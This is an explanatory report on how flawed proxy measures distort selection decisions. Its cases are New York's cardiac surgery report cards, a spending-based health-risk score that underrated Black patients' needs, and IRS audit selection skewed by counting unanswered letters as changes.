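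| Change in average prior-year hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, while bypass patients became noticeably healthier in the two states with report cards. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and for national trends, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards reduced the average severity of bypass patients' illness by about 4 to 5%.

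Some of the change may have been useful. The average illness of bypass patients stayed roughly constant at teaching hospitals in the two states, so the decline occurred at other hospitals. Heart-attack patients at the teaching hospitals became considerably sicker on average. If teaching hospitals are better at treating difficult cases, as Dranove and colleagues assume, report cards helped move some of the sickest patients to hospitals better able to treat them.

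### Costs and outcomes

Dranove and colleagues estimated that a heart-attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points after New York's report cards took effect, depending on which start date they assumed. The usual chance was 13.1%. The entire increase was among healthier patients, meaning those who had not been in hospital during the previous year.

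Sicker patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, but their chance of having an angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the blocked artery, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from a base of 8.8%. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about all invasive heart procedures for very ill people. Treatment also became slower, with fewer patients receiving either procedure within a day of admission.

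Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4%. Among healthier patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure fell by 0.2 percentage points. Compared with this group, sicker patients' rate of return rose by about 2.3 points for heart failure, on a base of 9.4%, and by about 0.5 points for another heart attack, on a base of 5.5%. The death rate among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the change was not statistically significant in another. Dranove and colleagues conclude that report cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

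Dranove and colleagues' evidence that surgeons selected healthier patients is stronger than their evidence of overall harm. The shift in bypass surgery towards healthier patients remained when they used only the three neighbouring states for comparison, and when they allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own long-term trend. The harm is harder to explain, because sicker patients' returns with heart failure rose by about 2 points in total, more than angioplasties fell. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a return, something else must have contributed. The rise is easier to explain when the comparison uses only neighbouring states. Sicker patients then had about 1 point fewer bypasses and 2 points fewer angioplasties, while returns with heart failure rose by about 1.5 points. That still implies one extra return for every two missing procedures, and they think that delays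 and changes in care that they could not observe also played a part. The increase in spending was no longer significant in the comparison with only neighbouring states.

### Studies that found fewer deaths

Other researchers thought the New York programme was a success. Hannan and colleagues found that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The best, middle and worst thirds of surgeons and hospitals all improved. Leivaditis and colleagues call this study one of the most influential.

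*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) examined whether the programme had made it harder for older people to get surgery. Apparently it had not, since older New Yorkers became significantly more likely to have a bypass, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care research. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide, without adjustment for risk.

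These results are compatible with selection. If surgeons refuse the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on falls even if no operation becomes safer. A rise in the total number of operations doesn't rule this out, since Dranove and colleagues found that all the extra operations went to healthier people. When they repeated their analysis using only people who had bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had done, they found that deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point after report cards. The wider group of heart-attack patients did not show this apparent improvement.

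Selection probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A fall of 4 to 5% in average illness seems small compared with a 41% fall in deaths, although spending is a crude measure of illness and surgeons may have selected patients on other grounds. Judging by the national figures, many of the deaths would probably have been avoided anyway as surgery improved. New York also began compiling the data in 1989, before publishing any of it, so some hospitals may have improved because they could see their own results.

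Report cards might also do more good over a longer period. Dranove and colleagues had at most four years of data after the first publication, too little time for many surgeons to leave the field or learn new skills. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* describes a study of New York from 1989 to 2002, which found that surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession. The study found no real evidence that patients used the ratings, although choosing a highly rated hospital could greatly reduce their risk of dying. If report cards improved surgery, they may have done so mainly through their effect on surgeons and hospitals.

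Not all programmes elsewhere show the same gains. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study of Cleveland, where hospitals also took part in public reporting. Deaths there declined at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that in the rest of the state.

### Changing which patients count

New York later reduced the penalty for treating some of the riskiest patients. *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (New York State Department of Health, 2018) explains that in 2006 the state began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its public reports on a trial basis. These patients have dangerously low blood pressure and an extremely high risk of death. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons and cardiologists became less reluctant to treat such patients after similar exclusions, but that some other high-risk groups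 may still receive too little treatment.

Angioplasty raised the same problem. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician level reports*, the state decided to stop publishing individual doctors' death rates for emergency angioplasty and related procedures, starting with the report on 2018 to 2021, but continued to publish hospitals' rates. Critics had complained that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients and exaggerating patients' other illnesses. Recording more illnesses raises the expected death rate, which lowers the adjusted one.

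Leaving a group out of the figures removes the incentive to refuse its members, but it also hides poor treatment of them. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. A hospital's results would then still include heart-attack patients whom its surgeons declined to operate on. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that these reports changed who had surgery. However, those reports were based on less detailed data, and doctors may have paid less attention to them.

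### A score trained on spending

Health systems used the patient score to choose people for high-risk care management, which gives patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year.

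The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary-care doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme. The model predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. It did not use race.

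Spending was a reasonable choice in some respects. Sick people generally cost more, insurers already have accurate cost records, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of ten widely used scores, including this one. But the programme's main purpose was to help people with serious health needs, and the hospital assumed that those with the greatest needs would benefit most. The score therefore used spending as a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit.

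### Patients with equal scores

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the use of spending as a proxy for need. They obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. If R is the score and H is a measure of how ill a patient later turns out to be, an unbiased score should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where E means the average. In words, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. The same equation can be applied to spending by replacing H with cost.

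The score passed this test for spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked only whether the model predicted its label equally well for both groups would have found little wrong.

The score failed the test for health. At its 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Judging by earlier research, the difference in the standard blood test for diabetes would imply a 30% difference in the risk of death.

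Both results are possible because Black patients received less care for the same amount of illness. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty travelling to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. The easy cases for the score were people whose illness had already led to large bills, and it ranked people too low if their need had not yet led to spending.

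To estimate how much the gap mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected list. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures describe the patients the hospital would have identified automatically. Of those actually enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. The simulation compared patients by illnesses that became known after the score had been calculated, and it replaced White patients with Black ones but never the reverse. The 46.5% is therefore best understood as a measure of the size of the gap, and a hospital could not expect to reach it just by training a better model.

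### Testing other labels

For a more realistic comparison, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data but with different target labels: total costs, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

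| Target label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but was also of some use for finding the others. Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while the shares of costs and illness changed much less. A tax agency faces a similar choice when it decides whether an audit model should predict the chance of an error or the amount of money involved.

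Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, taking as many from each band as it actually did, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, the share would have been 26.9%. The patients enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, while an equal number chosen purely for the worst predicted health would have accounted for 7.6%. These simulations leave out eligibility rules and practical obstacles to enrolment, so doctors weren't necessarily responsible for the whole difference.

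Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the score's developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer kept the same inputs and training process but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This trial does not show that hospitals received a better score. In 2019 the two sides still planned to include improvements in a future version.

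### Why the remedies differ

Surgeons could select cases because they could see when a patient was sicker than the risk model predicted, and publication gave them a reason to do so. A more detailed risk model would reduce this advantage. The patient score involved no such incentive. It missed people because it was trained on data about the care patients had received rather than the care they needed, so predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

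Goodhart's law fits the report cards better than the patient score. Publishing death rates changed surgeons' behaviour, so a comparison over time could reveal the effect. The gap between spending and need would have existed even if nobody had reacted to the score. The hospital could look for that gap in a single year's data by taking patients with equal scores and comparing them on an outcome other than cost.

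Selective labels were not the main difficulty either, because insurers had spending records for every patient, selected or not. If the hospital had enrolled some patients at random and judged the score by their later spending, the score would still have looked sound. A random sample can reveal this kind of bias only if someone also measures the patients' health.

Dranove and colleagues also used past hospital spending to measure illness, but the proxy is less dangerous in their study. They compared changes between states, so a constant gap between spending and need would largely cancel out. When a hospital ranks individual patients by predicted spending, the gap affects every decision.

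### Cost and need in later research

*Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to predict costs more accurately and more fairly across groups of patients, especially those with high needs. Better predictions could help an insurer set its budget. They would at best partly improve the choice of whom to help, because the score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined already predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

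*From Data to Wisdom* (2026) says that predicted spending can be useful for setting prices and financial reserves but may be the wrong basis for deciding who should receive more care. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats a patient's chronic illnesses and cost of care as separate outcomes. In its example, a model makes an error when it enrols a healthy person or fails to enrol a very sick one, whatever their care costs.

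Counting diagnosed illnesses can also understate how sick patients are. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. Someone with diabetes who never sees a doctor has no bills and no diagnosis, so a model trained on chronic conditions may miss that person just as a cost model would. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients averaged 4.94. If this meant that more of the Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap in health at equal scores was wider than the one the researchers measured.

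Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify which people extra care helps most. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) focuses on the health of the whole population. Its numerical example compares 1,626 patients who started chronic care management between April and July 2018 with 37,846 who received none, using records of 29 types of illness for each patient. Comparing these groups comes closer to measuring benefit than predicting need does, but without random assignment the groups may differ in ways that their records do not show.

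## The no-change rate in United States tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judges its choice of audits largely by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the return. A low rate should mean that auditors are finding errors and leaving honest taxpayers alone. But in many mail audits, the IRS also records a change when the taxpayer never answers its letters, so the rate can fall without auditors finding more errors.

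*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this problem in detail. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress, and the report examines how the IRS picks returns to audit among those that claim refundable credits. A refundable credit first cancels a person's tax, and the government then pays out whatever remains. Someone who owes $1,000 and qualifies for a $4,000 credit receives $3,000. Returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which goes to workers with low and moderate incomes, made up 78% of the refundable-credit audits that the IRS planned for fiscal year 2023.

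### Planning how many returns to audit

The responsible IRS division, Wage and Investment, decides how many audits to carry out for each type of case (each credit or combination of credits) before it selects any individual return. Its planners use a forecasting model called the Enterprise Planning Scenario Tool. They base the forecast on the results of past audits of each type, including how many taxpayers responded and how many audits ended in no change, agreement or default, and assume that future audits will turn out much the same. The tool then produces a schedule of how many returns of each type to audit, in which month and at which office.

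Planners can ask the tool to maximise or minimise four quantities:

- the dollars that audits protect or assess, meaning the revenue gained
- the no-change rate
- the cycle time, or how long an audit takes
- the response rate, or how many taxpayers reply by post.

The plan also has to fit the available staff hours and the supply of returns that show signs of error. Planners try several scenarios, and managers decide on the final version. Officials told GAO that in recent years they had built their plans to maximise dollars.

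### From a flagged return to a letter

The IRS then selects returns to fill the plan. Most come from an automated system called the Dependent Database, which supplied 264,577 of the division's 326,850 audits in fiscal year 2022, or 81%. Most of the others came from a program that screens for overstated income and tax withholding.

The Dependent Database first applies a set of rules to each return. Some rules check whether the same identification number appears on more than one return, and others check the filing status, the types of income or the size of a credit. The system also compares the children on a return with two outside databases. The Federal Case Registry holds child-support orders and custody details, and Kidlink, from the Social Security Administration, links children to their birth parents. The system automatically flags any return that either database contradicts.

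Neither database fully establishes who may claim a child. Kidlink covers only parents and children, so it can't directly confirm a valid claim by a grandparent. The registry can be out of date because families have to report changes themselves. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the registry wasn't reliable enough to justify freezing refunds without an ordinary audit. The IRS still uses the registry to choose which returns to audit, and officials told GAO that the data could be a strong sign of risk.

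Flagged returns next receive a risk score. From 2009 until 2024, a model called Systems Research and Application produced this score, using patterns it had found in past audits that predicted a change or no change. It contained 44 rules that predicted a change, each with a confidence value. The score combined the number of rules a return triggered with the total of their confidence values. GAO noticed that a return could trigger every rule that another did, plus others, and still score lower. An average would behave this way. If a return triggered one rule with a value of 0.9, its average would be 0.9, but triggering a second rule with a value of 0.5 would lower the average to 0.7.

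The IRS ranks the returns by score and works down from the top until it has selected the number it planned. It conducts all these audits by mail, usually before it pays the refund, and freezes the part of the refund from the credit until the audit ends. Taxpayers who send enough evidence to support their returns get a no-change result. Otherwise, the IRS recommends a change.

The employees who examine the returns don't write the rules or plan the audits. This separation prevents the kind of creaming that was possible in job-training centres, but the records that planners and developers later use can still be distorted.

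### What counts as a change

A default audit is one that the IRS closes against the taxpayer because they didn't reply, didn't send enough evidence or never signed the final report. If this happens before the refund goes out, the IRS automatically changes the return and keeps the disputed money. It records the case as a change, just as it would if an examiner had confirmed an error with the taxpayer's participation.

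IRS officials told GAO that 25% to 36% of Dependent Database audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 closed because the taxpayer did not respond, and that non-response accounted for about 60% of default audits in fiscal year 2023. If the 60% share also held for the earlier audits, default audits of all kinds would have made up roughly 42% to 60% of the Dependent Database total. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different years and perhaps different sets of audits.

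Consider an illustrative office that completes 1,000 audits with these results:

| Result | Audits | How the office records it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer proves the return correct | 100 | No change |
| The examiner confirms an error | 400 | Change |
| The taxpayer doesn't reply | 300 | Change |
| The taxpayer replies with insufficient evidence | 200 | Change |

The office has a no-change rate of 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The rate rises to 100 out of 700, or 14.3%, if it leaves out the 300 people who didn't reply, and to 100 out of 500, or 20%, if it leaves out all the default audits. The hit rate under the usual method is 90%, although examiners confirmed errors in only 40% of the audits.

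GAO recommended that the IRS calculate all three no-change rates. None of them necessarily equals the share of audited people whose returns were correct. Let u be the share of the 300 non-respondents whose returns were in fact correct, and v the same share among the 200 people with insufficient replies. The true share of correct returns is

(100 + 300u + 200v) ÷ 1,000.

This is 10% if every default audit involved a real error and 60% if none did. It would be 12.5% if 5% of the people in both groups had filed correct returns, and 35% if half had. The rate without default audits, 20%, is right only if people who defaulted were as likely to have correct returns as those who completed the process. So removing the default audits doesn't solve the problem of missing information, but managers can compare the three rates to see how much the answer depends on that information.

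### How silence could affect later choices

For any type of case, the usual no-change rate is the share of people who complete the audit multiplied by the no-change rate among those people. A planner who sees only the usual rate can't tell whether it is low because errors are frequent or because few people reply.

Suppose a quarter of the people in each of two types of case have filed correct returns. They are as likely to reply to the audit as everyone else, and when they do, it ends with no change. If 90% of people reply in the first type, its no-change rate is 22.5%. If only 50% reply in the second, its rate is 12.5%. The second type looks much more productive, although errors are equally common in both.

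If an office audits 1,000 returns of each type, its overall no-change rate is 17.5%. If it then moves all 2,000 audits to the second type, the rate drops to 12.5%, but it still audits 500 people whose returns were correct. The second type is easier in this example because its taxpayers are less likely to reply and complete the audit, so the number of people who lose a credit they deserved rises from 150 to 250.

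The scoring model is trained to predict whether an audit will lead to a change, and the IRS counts default audits before a refund as changes. Unless developers remove these audits from the training data, the model may learn to predict which taxpayers won't respond as well as which returns contain errors. The returns it selects would then add more default audits to the data used for later plans and models, creating a feedback loop.

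GAO wrote only that the division "could be disproportionately selecting" returns likely to end in default. It did not estimate how many audits would have gone to different people under another calculation. That would require at least rebuilding the audit plans and scores with default audits left out.

The closest evidence comes from a pilot of the scoring model that replaced the old one in 2024. The new model selected largely different returns and achieved a lower no-change rate, but a high share of its audits ended in default. A model that had learned to predict non-response would produce this pattern, and a model that was good at finding false claims might too, because people who know they can't prove a claim have little reason to answer. The pilot results don't show which explanation applies, and GAO doesn't give the new model's no-change rate excluding default audits.

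### Who does not reply

The IRS has tried to find out why people don't respond to audits, but officials point out that these people are hard to study because they don't respond to researchers either. Its research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than taxpayers of other races. The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so its researchers estimate race from names and locations. Other researchers have found racial disparities in audit rates, mostly among people who claim the EITC.

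GAO also cites the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS and reported that default audits may be more common among people with low incomes and people who claim the EITC. People with low incomes are more likely to have difficulty reading or to speak limited English, which makes an official letter harder to answer. They also move more often, so the letter may arrive late or not at all. Many have no bank account, which can make it harder to prove their income and expenses even if they reply.

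All these obstacles could affect someone with a valid claim, but they don't show how often the claims are valid. Someone who has recently moved and speaks little English may also have made a mistake with a complicated credit. Evidence about who doesn't reply is therefore a weaker guide to whether claims are valid than evidence about how many of these people would have won.

IRS officials said that earlier research, which only partly addressed the question, did not suggest that many non-respondents would be eligible for the EITC. They accepted that some probably would be, and that estimates of non-compliance might therefore be too high. In their more recent research, they estimated that the overstatement was similar for Black taxpayers and others. If so, default audits would affect the overall estimate of non-compliance more than the comparison between the two groups. Even a small proportion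 of wrong results could still affect many people. If 10% of the non-respondents in the 1,000 illustrative audits had valid claims, 30 people would have lost money they were owed, compared with 100 who successfully defended their returns.

### The IRS's defence

The IRS has a reasonable case for pursuing a low no-change rate. It sees sparing compliant taxpayers an audit as part of treating people fairly, and auditing correct returns takes examiners' time away from incorrect ones. Officials also note that EITC claims have high rates of improper payment, and that EITC audits are narrow and fairly quick, so the IRS can do more of them.

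The proof by Flores and colleagues partly supports this argument. It shows that if every recorded hit is a real case, a higher hit rate both spares innocent people and finds more real cases. But an office that raises its hit rate by auditing more people who don't answer may do neither.

A stronger point in the IRS's favour is that its planners had recently maximised dollars rather than minimised the no-change rate. They also told GAO that different weights on the objectives tended to produce similar plans. They said that, with the same resources, a plan designed only to protect revenue resembled one designed for the best cycle time. If they were right, the no-change rate may have had little influence on how many audits of each type the IRS planned.

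GAO infers from this similarity that the IRS could give weight to demographic equity without losing much revenue. That may be right, but the plans could also be alike because staff hours and the supply of flagged returns leave the IRS little choice, in which case adding another objective would change little. Comparing plans with and without an equity objective would test this more directly than comparing plans built around revenue and cycle time.

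Maximising dollars may not avoid the problem with default audits either. When a taxpayer doesn't respond before a refund goes out, the IRS keeps the money. If it counts this as protected revenue, a case type with many unanswered letters will look productive in dollars as well. Of the four objectives, only maximising the response rate clearly steers selection away from such cases.

The planning tool also doesn't choose individual returns. The IRS uses the Dependent Database for that, and GAO found that the IRS judged the database mainly by its no-change rate. Staff met each year to review the database's performance but had no systematic process for examining all its inputs and assumptions. Some of its risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS replied that it already judged selection by both revenue and the no-change rate, and GAO planned to check whether this was enough.

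The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations. It said it had substantially reduced its postal audits of certain refundable credits starting in fiscal year 2024, because relying too heavily on audits to resolve basic errors can reduce the number of eligible people who receive the credits. Helping people file correctly would prevent some of these errors without an audit.

### More tax per hour, more audits with no change

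In another part of the IRS, the no-change rate and the dollar results supported opposite conclusions. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) independently oversees the IRS. Its report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (May 2025) describes a pilot of a new model for selecting individual tax returns to audit. The model belongs to the division for small businesses and self-employed people and is separate from the Dependent Database.

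The IRS trains the new selection model on current returns without audit results, so the model can't learn to treat an unanswered letter as proof of an error. A companion model uses the same data to predict each line of a return from the other lines. Large differences between the predicted and reported amounts count as signs of risk, and the selection model combines the risks it finds on a return into a single score. For many lines, it assumes that non-compliant taxpayers understate their income or overstate their expenses.

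In the pilot, the model appeared likely to produce more additional tax per hour of examination than the existing method, but also a higher no-change rate. When TIGTA reported, management had not decided whether to deploy it. The choice resembles the one facing the hypothetical office with 1,000 staff hours. A manager who cared only about the no-change rate would reject the model, even though it looked better for revenue.

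TIGTA gives no figures for either difference, so readers cannot tell how many more people would go through a needless audit for each additional dollar. Before it could use the model, the IRS also had to address a former Treasury secretary's instruction not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households with incomes below $400,000.

High no-change rates are common in audits of large organisations, where selection is difficult. An earlier TIGTA audit found that nearly half of the corporate audits selected using an older scoring model in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 ended with no change. A partnership can have thousands of partners, with several layers of other partnerships between them and the business, so an examiner may struggle to trace a transaction to the person who owes the tax. A no-change result in such an audit doesn't necessarily mean the return was correct.

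### Why early no-change rates are too high

Audits that end in no change also tend to close sooner than those that find an error, because an examiner who finds one has to work out the amount, explain it and perhaps deal with objections. IRS managers raised this point about the recent tax years in TIGTA's report, for which many audits were still open.

Suppose an office starts 100 audits, of which 30 will end in no change and 70 in a change. After a year it has closed 24 of the 30 but only 16 of the 70. The no-change rate is then 24 out of 40, or 60%, but it will be 30% once all the audits have closed. A manager who compared this year's partial rate with the final rate from several years ago would think selection had become much worse.

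This can make a new model look bad simply because its audits are recent. Comparing both models' audits after the same length of time is fairer, but if the new model chooses more complicated returns, its successful audits will take longer and its early no-change rate will still be too high. It is safer to compare the models once nearly all the audits on both sides have finished.

Waiting for audit results is inconvenient for developers who want to improve a model each year. For tax year 2021, the first audits could begin in October 2022, and the IRS made its last run of the companion model in February 2023. Only audits that opened and closed between those dates could have supplied results in time for that run. TIGTA still recommended that the IRS use audit results to refine its models, for instance by no longer recommending an issue for examination if examining it consistently led to no tax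 adjustment. If developers relied only on early results, they might drop issues that take a long time to prove.

Waiting for the audits to finish would remove this error but not the problem of selective labels. A model that had relied only on current returns would begin to reflect past auditors' successes and failures. TIGTA still has a good reason for its advice, because without audit results an agency can tell that a return is unusual but not whether unusual returns contain errors. The IRS agreed to the recommendation, subject to staffing constraints and new Treasury guidance. A January 2026 copy of TIGTA's recommendations still listed it as open, along with the other two from the same report.

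### GAO's recommendations two years later

All six of GAO's recommendations were also still open in July 2026, but the latest IRS responses on its list dated from January 2025. The IRS said then that it would present the three no-change rates at its annual Dependent Database review that June, and that it expected to finish guidance on using equity research in audit plans by January 2026. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has seen enough evidence of action, so the IRS may have acted on some of them. But GAO had not confirmed the simplest remedy, which is to calculate the no-change rate with and without the default audits.

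Return Integrity and Compliance Services, the office that helped develop the new scoring model, had lost 18% of its staff by May 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IRS faces major management challenges in FY 2026*.

### Staff cuts and the balance of audits

The IRS has also lost many of its auditors. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), a tax lawyer's account of an August 2026 TIGTA report, says the number of audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 19,612 a year later and 17,517 by January 2026. Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion between the two fiscal years. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) adds that the small-business division started no new audits from March until September 2025.

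Cuts of this kind could push the IRS towards postal audits, which need less time than visits by an examiner. The amounts of additional tax that auditors proposed are consistent with a modest shift:

| Fiscal year | Field audits | Postal audits | Postal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $24.1 billion | $7.8 billion | 24% |
| 2024 | $23.0 billion | $6.0 billion | 21% |
| 2025 | $19.1 billion | $7.7 billion | 29% |

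The postal figure for 2023 and the field figure for 2024 are the total minus the figure for the other type, which is correct only if the two types make up the whole total. If they do, the tax proposed in postal audits was about the same in 2025 as in 2023, while the tax proposed in field audits fell by a fifth. The low postal figure for 2024 may be partly due to the IRS's decision to do fewer audits of refundable credits that year.

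Dollar totals don't show how many people received each kind of audit, and a few large field audits can change them considerably. IRS's *Compliance presence* reports 497,621 audits closed in fiscal year 2025. Without separate counts of postal and field audits for each year, the shift in the balance of cases is only a plausible interpretation of the dollar totals. Many field audits also take more than a year, so those that closed in 2025 often began before the cuts.

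Counts of audits started are more current, and they show little change in the balance between richer and poorer individuals. According to Taxgirl, the IRS started about 58,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal year 2024 and 43,000 in 2025. For everyone else, it started 329,000 and 264,000. The richer group's share therefore fell only from 15% to 14%. These counts imply that the total fell by 21%, but the article reports 30%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

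The decline for partnerships was much steeper, but most of it came before the staff cuts. The IRS started 6,709 partnership audits in fiscal year 2023, 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025. TIGTA attributes the fall to a reorganisation, staff transfers and training delays as well as the later cuts. The IRS had not abandoned complicated cases altogether, since new audits of large corporations rose by 17% in 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

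An early count suggested that departures were more heavily concentrated among staff who handle complex audits. The Spokesman-Review's *IRS lost 31% of tax auditors in DOGE downsizing, watchdog finds* reports that 31% of revenue agents, who audit the most complicated returns, had left, compared with 10% of tax examiners, who do more routine reviews. That count covered only the first months of the cuts, and many more employees left afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the difference lasted.

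Staff shortages may also have changed the no-change rate directly. In Kiplinger's *Fewer Agents, Fewer Audits*, a tax firm describes several clients whose audits ended unexpectedly in no change. One examiner said the IRS was closing the case "due to resource constraints" and told the firm to disregard outstanding requests for documents. This is anecdotal evidence from one firm, but such closures would raise the no-change rate even if the IRS had chosen the right returns.

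A larger share of postal audits could instead lower the no-change rate, because unanswered letters count as changes. KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers in 2026 that the agency was using technology to target audits more efficiently. The overall no-change rate would be a poor test of his claim. A better test would compare postal and field audits separately, exclude default audits and cases that examiners abandoned for lack of staff, and wait for the slower audits to finish.

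## Random tax audits as a test of other selection rules

Because of selective labels, the IRS's ordinary audit results can't show whether a different selection rule would have done better. Researchers working with the IRS and the Treasury have therefore used the random check sample from the IRS's National Research Program (NRP) to test rules that the IRS never adopted. They found that changing what a model predicts can move audits to very different people, and that the no-change rate is a poor guide to which version of the model is better.

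### How the research audits work

The programme sorts taxpayers into classes by income and the credits they claim, divides each class into smaller groups called strata, and picks returns at random from each stratum. Examiners check each return almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only a few suspicious items. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, put the sample at about 15,000 returns a year, though it had been shrinking.

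The IRS needs the sample mainly to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate of $441 billion. The IRS also uses the sample to measure improper payments of certain credits and to train the Discriminant Function System, an older scoring model for ordinary audits.

To simulate a selection rule, researchers treat the sample as if it were all the returns in the country. They apply the rule using only what the IRS would have known before an audit, then look up what examiners found on the returns it selects. Each sampled return has a weight, roughly the number of returns nationwide that it represents. If a rule selects a return with a weight of 2,000, and examiners found $3,000 of unpaid tax on it, the researchers credit the rule with $6 million. They can test any rule this way because every return in the sample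 was audited.

Researchers can also work out the best possible selection, which they call an oracle, by ranking returns by the unpaid tax that examiners found. No agency could use an oracle, but it shows how far a real rule falls short.

### Predicting an error or predicting its size

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used research audits from 2010 to 2014 to compare models trained to predict whether a return understated tax by more than $200 with models trained to predict the amount of the understatement. They trained the models on three-quarters of the sample and tested them on the rest. Each model could select up to 0.644% of returns for audit, or about 1.1 million a year, which was the average audit rate in that period.

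The simplest model was linear, similar to what the IRS has traditionally used. The others, random forests and gradient boosting, combine many small decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns.

| Model | Target label | Extra tax found per year | No-change rate | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Error or no error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Error or no error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
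| Gradient boosting | Error or no error | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Size of error | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Size of error | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |
| Oracle | Actual size of error | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

A manager who judged models by their no-change rate would choose the random forest trained to predict whether a return contains an error, even though it found the least tax of all. It predicted errors better than the linear model did but found half as much tax. A random forest trained to predict the size of the error found more than three times as much tax as the first forest.

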